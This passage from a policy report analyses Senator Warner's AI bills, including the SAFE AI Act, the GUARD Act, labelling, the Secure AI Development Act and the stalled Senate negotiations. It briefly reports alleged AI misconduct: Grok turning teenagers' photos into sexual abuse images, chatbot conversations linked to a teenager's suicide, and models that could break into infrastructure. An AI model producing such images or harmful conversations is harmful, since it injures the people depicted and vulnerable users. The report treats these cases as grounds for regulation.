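Warner's SAFE TECH Act might have produced a similar result through its clause on services that create or fund speech. On a plain reading, a developer whose chatbot invents a libel has created speech, so it would lose protection. That would change little for chatbots if Cox is right about the present law. The clause could matter more for content that a person and an AI produce together, such as the Facebook advertisements. Under Warner's wording, a service might lose protection even if its tool had only corrected a scammer's grammar. This is only a reading of the text, as the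 sponsors wrote the clause in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and no court has interpreted it.

### Warner's SAFE AI Act

Warner's own proposal on AI liability, from July 2026, is much narrower. The U.S. Senate's *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), or SAFE AI Act, deals with sexual images and applies to models that generate realistic images or video, so it would not help Starbuck or the restaurant owner.

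The bill contains a private right of action, meaning that injured people could sue without waiting for the government. It gives that right to:

- anyone whose image or likeness appears in child sexual abuse images;
- anyone harmed because a developer lacked "sufficiently robust technical controls" to stop a model from producing such images of them, or harmed by the person who generated the images;
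- developers whose controls someone else has subverted.

The bill's text limits lawsuits to images of children, so adults whose faces AI puts into sexual images could not sue under it. *Safeguarding Against Fabricated Exploitation Through Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a summary on the bill-tracking site PolicyRisk, suggests that they could.

The required state of mind depends on the defendant. The bill forbids anyone to "deliberately" make, import or offer a product for defeating a model's controls. It sets no such requirement for a developer with weak controls, so a victim would not have to prove that the developer knew about the weakness. A defendant who had no reason to know it was breaking the law could ask the judge to reduce or cancel the damages.

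A victim who won could choose either a fixed $50,000 or their actual losses plus the violator's profits. The judge could award up to three times that amount, but only if the defendant broke the law again within three years of losing an earlier case. The judge could also order a product changed or destroyed. The losing side could have to pay the winner's legal fees, which might discourage a family from suing a large company over a doubtful claim.

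The drafting leaves it unclear whether developers with weak controls would be liable. Damages are available against "a person committing a violation of this section", but the only thing the section forbids private companies and individuals to do is deal in products for defeating controls. It doesn't require developers to install controls or forbid anyone to generate the images. A developer could therefore argue that weak controls are not a violation. A judge might well respond that Congress would not have given victims a right to sue developers with nothing to recover, but adding one sentence would remove the doubt.

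The bill does not mention Section 230 either, so a developer could still raise it as a defence, and the court would have to decide who created the image. Perhaps Warner considers the point obvious, given what his colleagues told him in 2023. But he has complained for years about companies using Section 230 to end cases early, and his bill does not prevent developers from trying to do the same.

The rest of the bill uses the government's buying power. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) would have 90 days to start work on benchmarks for preventing abusive images and 180 days to set up a testing programme. Sen. Mark Warner's office calls the programme a "testing and verification process", but developers could decline to participate. Federal agencies could not buy or use a model that failed the relevant NIST standard. The ban would also cover a model that a federal court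 had found to have produced child sexual abuse images or nonconsensual intimate images of an identifiable adult. Agencies would have 180 days to remove such a model, though they could let the developer fix it at its own expense.

Jon Husted, an Ohio Republican, joined as a co-sponsor on August 7, 2026. PolicyRisk listed the bill as introduced, with no votes on it.

### Three teenagers and Grok

One lawsuit gives an idea of how the bill would work. In March 2026, three teenagers from Tennessee sued xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, in federal court in California. They allege that its chatbot, Grok, turned photos of them into child sexual abuse material (Miller, 2026, *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*).

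If Warner's bill had been law at the time, each teenager could have sued xAI as the developer. They would have had to show that its controls were not robust enough, and the images would have been their best evidence. xAI could have answered that Section 230 protected it because a user supplied the photos and asked for the result. Seeborg's reasoning about the Facebook advertisements would have helped the teenagers, because the photos were innocuous until Grok altered them. xAI could also have relied on the gap in the drafting.

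If the teenagers had won and chosen the fixed sum, they would have received $150,000 between them, or up to $450,000 if xAI had recently lost a similar case. Either amount is large for a family but very small for xAI. An order to change Grok would probably cost the company more, as would paying a large number of victims.

The teenagers might also want to sue whoever typed the prompts. xAI sued a user for the first time in July 2026, accusing a South Carolina man of using Grok to make sexual abuse images of children, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*. Warner's bill would give developers a right to sue, but only against someone who broke the ban on products for defeating controls. A developer couldn't use that right against a man who only typed prompts into Grok, because he hasn't made or sold such a product.

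A group of women has brought a proposed class action against xAI over sexual deepfakes, and Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports that a California judge refused to pause it or move it to Texas. Warner's bill would give adult victims like them no new claim. But if the women won under existing law and the court found that Grok had made the images, federal agencies might have to stop using it. That could be a bigger threat than the $50,000 to a company that wants government contracts.

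### Chatbots for children, and labels

Some of the worst allegations against chatbots concern conversations, which the SAFE AI Act does not cover. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. According to the Institute for Security and Technology, the lawsuit over his death treats the chatbot as a defectively designed product, so the plaintiffs can argue about how the company built it as well as what it said.

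Warner joined Hawley, Blumenthal and two other senators in introducing the GUARD Act on October 28, 2025. It would ban companies from providing AI companions to minors and require companions to tell all users that they are not human and have no professional credentials. It would also criminalize knowingly offering minors a companion that solicits or produces sexual content. In his office's *Warner Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Warner said Congress could not afford to wait "until more kids are hurt". The office's list of provisions includes no right for parents to sue, so enforcement would depend mainly on the government.

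The ban raises a privacy objection because a company can keep minors out only by checking everyone's age, and adults may not want to show identification before talking to a chatbot about their health or marriage. The ban would also apply to teenagers whom a companion helps. Because the crime requires knowledge, a company might prefer not to learn its users' ages unless the law forces it to check.

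States have been using existing laws. On October 14, 2026, eight state attorneys general filed separate lawsuits against OpenAI, and many of their accusations resemble those Meta settled with states in August (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*).

Warner's other recent bill relies on disclosure. He introduced the AI Labeling Act with Brian Schatz and John Curtis, a Utah Republican, on June 25, 2026, after an earlier version failed to become law. It would require AI-generated images, video and audio to carry one label that people can see and another that software can read. Chatbots would have to disclose that they are AI. Developers and the major social media platforms would have to work together so that users could check what they were seeing, according to *Warner, Schatz, Curtis Introduce Bipartisan Legislation To Provide More Transparency* (2026),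 from Senator Warner's office. Actors' and writers' unions and the consumer group Public Citizen support the bill.

Labels would help most with the fraud and fake news photos that the sponsors have in mind, provided the labels stay attached. A scammer has a strong incentive to remove them, and once people expect labels, a fake without one may look more believable. Warner himself told Politico in 2023 that he had reservations about letting companies apply the labels.

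A label may not help the victims of a false or abusive image much. A sexual deepfake of a teenager humiliates her even if everyone knows it is fake. In libel cases, labels could help the companies. OpenAI won in Georgia partly because it had warned users that ChatGPT might be wrong, and Google has made the same argument against Starbuck. If Congress required a notice on every chatbot, developers would have another reason to argue that nobody should have believed the answer.

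## Does the comparison hold, and has Congress moved faster on AI?

The social media record supports Warner's distrust of voluntary promises, but it is less useful for deciding what AI rules should contain. Congress has been quicker to write bills on AI than it was on social media, but by early December 2026 it had not passed a law on how companies test and release their most advanced models.

### Promises about deepfakes

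In 2024, leading technology companies signed the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. That May, Warner wrote to every signatory to ask what it was doing to honor the accord. On March 16, 2026, he wrote to 17 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google, according to *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), from his office. He told them that voluntary efforts were "no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation" but counted those efforts among the few meaningful protections in place before the midterms.

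Warner asked AI developers to attach visible watermarks and content credentials, which record in a file how it was made. He asked platforms to check uploads for these marks and to run detection software on files without them. Suppose someone generates a video of an election official announcing that a polling station has closed. A platform can label the video if the file carries a mark, but it has only its detection software if the generator added no mark or the forger removed it. One uncooperative developer can therefore weaken the system for everyone, which is a good reason to prefer a law to a pledge.

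By October Warner had sent a "fairly testy letter" to 25 companies, accusing them of breaking their promise to remove or clearly label AI-generated election fakes. "They have hugely failed at this," he told Virginia reporters (Belmore, 2026, *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*). Senior Democrats also warned the companies of "backsliding" on election security (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Democrats warn tech firms of election security ‘backsliding’ ahead of midterms*). The day before the vote, *Tech companies brace for AI-driven election misinformation* (Dille, 2026) described companies under pressure to protect the election as more Americans turned to AI for information.

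Warner's verdict is hard to check because he was judging the companies' effort rather than the damage done by fakes. In his March letter, he accepted that the fakes of 2024 had largely failed to affect the elections. The accord's title also named only the 2024 elections, so a company that did less in 2026 could say it had broken no promise. That helps Warner's case for legislation, since a statute would have stayed in force.

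Some of the fakes also came from the National Republican Senatorial Committee, the Republican Party's Senate campaign arm. Warner's office complained about the committee's AI-generated videos of a senator and a Senate candidate. A platform that removed them would have been deleting a major party's campaign material, and Congress would face the same difficulty if it ordered platforms to remove such videos.

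### Companies that ask for rules

AI companies have behaved somewhat differently from social media companies. *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to slow down that month, and that OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The PBS News headline *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) would have been surprising in the years when, as Warner recalls, the industry told legislators not to worry.

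Under the arrangements the companies prefer, they would still do much of the regulating themselves. Several proposed a self-regulatory body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, a private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers under government supervision. On September 29, technology executives and President Trump signed a joint commitment that made every company "responsible for developing its own technology safely". The signatories agreed that "over time, it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Asked why anyone should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump answered, "Because they're outstanding people" (Roll Call, *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House*, 2026).

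Brian Schatz, the Hawaii Democrat who works with Warner on AI bills, gave a better reason for doubt on the Senate floor that day. Some of these companies were approaching the largest stock market launches in history, and he asked whether they would put safety ahead of their share price. OpenAI's decision to pause is some evidence that it would, because a pause is expensive, but OpenAI can end the pause whenever it likes.

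NPR reported in September 2026 that Google had helped write chatbot laws while seeking exemptions. That episode more closely fits Warner's older complaint that companies like regulation until they see the wording.

### Do social media remedies suit AI?

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a technology policy think tank, draws nearly the opposite lesson from social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, its analyst Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are now copying bad social media rules. She cites age checks for all users, content restrictions and outright bans, which she says cut children off from useful tools and inconvenience adults without addressing the actual dangers.

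Her criticism applies directly to the GUARD Act, the bill Warner co-sponsored to keep AI companions away from minors, whose full name includes age verification. She wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag". A parent would set it once, and the device would tell apps and websites that the user is a child, so adults would not have to prove their age to every chatbot. But the flag is optional, so it would not protect children whose parents never switch it on.

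Ambrose writes that recent child suicides and other events have established a clear need for effective chatbot rules, and she wants companies to address conversations about suicide. Her dispute with Warner is therefore about which rules Congress should write. It concerns children's use of chatbots and does not extend to his proposals on testing advanced models.

The comparison works less well for jobs. Alex Kantrowitz, who interviewed Warner for the Big Technology Podcast in March 2026, rightly suggested that job losses call for different policy from disputes over social media feeds. Narrowing Section 230 might help someone cheated by a scam advertisement, but it wouldn't help a graduate who can't find a first job in accounting. Warner's proposals on work rely on taxes and training, and take almost nothing from his social media bills.

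### What courts and states did without Congress

Warner's argument relies heavily on Congress's inaction, but rules can also come from other sources. Plaintiffs won verdicts against Meta and YouTube in 2026 without a new federal statute, and Meta settled with a group of states in August.

States and federal regulators are also acting on AI, and sooner than they did on social media. Ambrose counted nearly 100 state bills on chatbots by August 2026. Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails. The Federal Trade Commission used its existing powers to subpoena OpenAI and Anthropic for documents on recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

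So Warner overstates the case if he means that nobody can hold a technology company accountable until Congress acts. But a jury usually hears about a product only after it has hurt someone, and the case may take years. That may be tolerable for a badly designed social media feed, but lawsuits are a poor way to find out whether a new AI model can break into a power company's network. Warner's case for federal legislation is strongest for risks like this, because no jury can order every developer to have its models tested before release.

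### The July 2026 package

The six bills Warner introduced on July 21, 2026, cover much more than safety. One is his SAFE AI Act on abusive sexual images, and another is the Secure AI Development Act on testing. The other four, as Sen. Mark Warner's office described them, are:

- **Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act:** large data centres would have to publish their energy and water use, and AI data centres would have to meet environmental standards to get a valuable tax break.
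- **AI AGENT Act:** trusted AI agents, meaning programs that carry out tasks online for a user, could work on the major platforms but would have to act in the user's interest.
- **National Workforce Transition Fund:** money from limiting the data centre tax break would pay for retraining, tuition and grants to employers who keep or redeploy staff.
- **PHD Talent Act:** universities would get help to create faster routes from undergraduate study to doctorates in fields such as AI.

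The AI AGENT Act is the bill that most clearly builds on Warner's social media work. His failed ACCESS Act would have let people appoint an outside service to manage their accounts on a large platform, and the new bill applies much the same idea to software. He argued in his floor speech that a few dominant companies had become gatekeepers and that users should decide where their data goes.

The data centre bill covers facilities that draw 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI. A company that knowingly fails to report could face a penalty of up to $100,000 a day. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, notes that the draft does not specify which federal agency would collect the money.

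### The Secure AI Development Act

The Secure AI Development Act would create the first federal requirement that developers let the government examine advanced models before release. Under the text of the U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), the process would work like this:

1. A new board at NIST, the federal standards institute, develops tests for which abilities pose a serious risk to national security, the economy or public safety.
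2. A developer whose model has such abilities, or could gain them through modification, enters it in a public register.
3. At least 21 days before release, the developer gives the National Security Agency (NSA) everything it needs to run the model, including the weights, the numbers that a model learns in training.
4. The NSA shares security advice based on testing.
5. The developer decides whether to follow the advice.

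Operators of critical infrastructure could also use the test facility. An electricity company might learn that a new model could get into its control systems, and then fix the weakness before the model's public release.

King & Spalding points out that the bill would not require government approval before a model's release or make a developer fix anything. It also does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days. A developer could provide access to a dangerous model on time, receive an alarming report and release the model anyway. The fines, at least $100,000 a day, apply only if a developer fails to provide access. At the minimum rate, a year of fines would total $36.5 million, which the largest AI companies could afford, though the bill sets no maximum.

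The bill would still change the current arrangement. Under a June 2026 executive order, companies can voluntarily submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release. In August, Warner joined four other Democratic senators in complaining that the administration's oversight was unpredictable and its standards opaque (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight*, 2026). A fixed rule might suit developers better than unpredictable oversight, even if they disliked the rule.

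Companies, public bodies, campaign groups and researchers could voluntarily report AI failures to NIST in confidence, and NIST would add anonymised accounts to a public database. Warner took the idea from aviation, where, he said, companies "are encouraged to report problems" and learn from them before a disaster. Confidentiality makes it easier to admit a mistake, but a company that fears embarrassment or a lawsuit could still choose not to report.

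The Hugging Face incident, which Warner cited that week, shows a gap in the bill. OpenAI was still testing the model internally. The bill's duty to give the NSA access depends on a planned release, so that duty might not yet have applied, and OpenAI would have been free not to report what happened.

### The bill that Cruz blocked

Two months later Warner and Schatz introduced a stricter bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act of 2026, Belmore reported. Warner asked the Senate to pass this bill, not the Secure AI Development Act, by unanimous consent on September 29.

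| | Secure AI Development Act (July) | AI Risk Management and Security Act (September) |
|---|---|---|
| Who gets early access | The NSA | A new AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department |
| How early | 21 days before release | 45 days before release |
| Safety requirements | Voluntary advice | Enforceable standards, security controls and safety plans |
| Incident reports | Voluntary | Within 30 days, or 72 hours for an imminent threat to national security |

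Warner told the Senate that the request was "as pared down as possible". That was true of the bill's subject matter, which left out jobs, data centres and agents, but its demands on developers were much heavier than in July. The mandatory reports would fill the gap that the Hugging Face incident exposed.

Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, blocked the request. He said the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and that he preferred a role for "independent judges". He wanted any federal standard to deal with what he called a patchwork of state laws, and he stressed the race with China. He also said Congress should not legislate on AI "hastily or in a closed manner".

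The complaint about haste was reasonable, because the bill was five days old and unanimous consent would have skipped the committee and any chance to amend it. Cruz's alternative was a bill on catastrophic risks, which he was negotiating with Amy Klobuchar and the Republican leader, John Thune. But on the morning of his objection, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that those talks were at a standstill and that the committee would not act before the election. Cruz told them he was "frustrated by that".

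The disagreement does not split strictly along party lines. Hawley, a Republican, called the same day for mandatory testing of models before release. Cruz himself has a bill with Schatz that would give parents more control over children's chatbots. The Senate passed two other Warner bills that week, on health care cybersecurity and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*).

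House Speaker Mike Johnson argued that AI companies "can self-police" and that a moratorium on development would make America lose its lead over China. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, rejected Trump's description of the AI warnings as a "hoax" but still wanted industry to draft the first rules (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). These objections are about what government should do and would remain even without lobbyists, so they don't fit well with Warner's claim that companies stop the bills.

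### State laws and data centres

Much of the argument in Congress is about pre-emption, in which a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. Companies complain that fifty sets of rules are hard to follow, and states respond that they are the only ones writing rules.

Warner sides with the states on this. When the White House published a framework for AI legislation in March 2026, he said it took "some steps in the right direction" but lacked substance and threatened the states' power to protect their citizens. He noted that the Senate had rejected the administration's previous attempt to limit that power by 99 votes to 1 (Sen. Mark Warner's office, *Warner Statement on the White House’s AI Legislative Framework*, 2026). He also criticized the framework for not addressing AI-generated disinformation.

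Warner accepts pre-emption in some cases. His data centre bill would override state contract law where a confidentiality agreement would otherwise keep a facility's water or electricity use secret. In 2023 he complained that inaction on social media had let individual states take the lead. The two positions are consistent if he wants federal rules but doesn't want Congress to cancel state rules before it has written its own.

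Pre-emption also divides people who want AI legislation. A House bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would have required large developers to publish safety frameworks while blocking state laws on AI development for three years. The bill lost support among some safety advocates and Democrats because of the block on state laws.

Warner has been much harsher about stopping construction. On the day in March that Bernie Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a national moratorium on new AI data centres, he called the idea "idiocy" and said it would let China move quicker (Axios, *Sen. Warner calls AI data center moratorium championed by AOC "idiocy"*). In September, Cruz used the same argument to resist Warner's testing bill, though it has more force against a halt to all new data centres than against a 45-day wait before one model's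 release.

### Where federal legislation stands

Congress has legislated on AI at least once. The Take It Down Act, which Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images, including AI-generated ones, without the consent of the person shown, and required platforms to remove them on request. Because the law also covers social media, it is another exception to Warner's claim that every social media bill failed.

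Most other efforts stopped partway through Congress. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act unanimously in spring 2026, but leaders had not scheduled a full Senate vote when PYMNTS's *Unanimous Senate Judiciary Committee Advances GUARD Act* (2026) appeared in May. Warner says the Intelligence Committee twice passed provisions requiring security agencies to plan for threats from advanced AI, and that Trump's allies in Congress removed them both times.

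The AI bills at least came early. Hawley and Blumenthal introduced their AI liability bill about seven months after ChatGPT's release, whereas Facebook was 17 years old when Warner introduced the SAFE TECH Act.

According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet*, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on the most advanced AI by December 4, 2026, but none had become law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, which Warner's July bill would not, and none would override stronger state laws. One is a revised version of Trahan's bill. Another, a discussion draft, is also called the SAFE AI Act but is unrelated to Warner's bill of that name.

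Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then take the majority. Chamber of Progress, a technology policy coalition, has already asked the new Congress to set AI safety standards (Dille, 2026, *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*).
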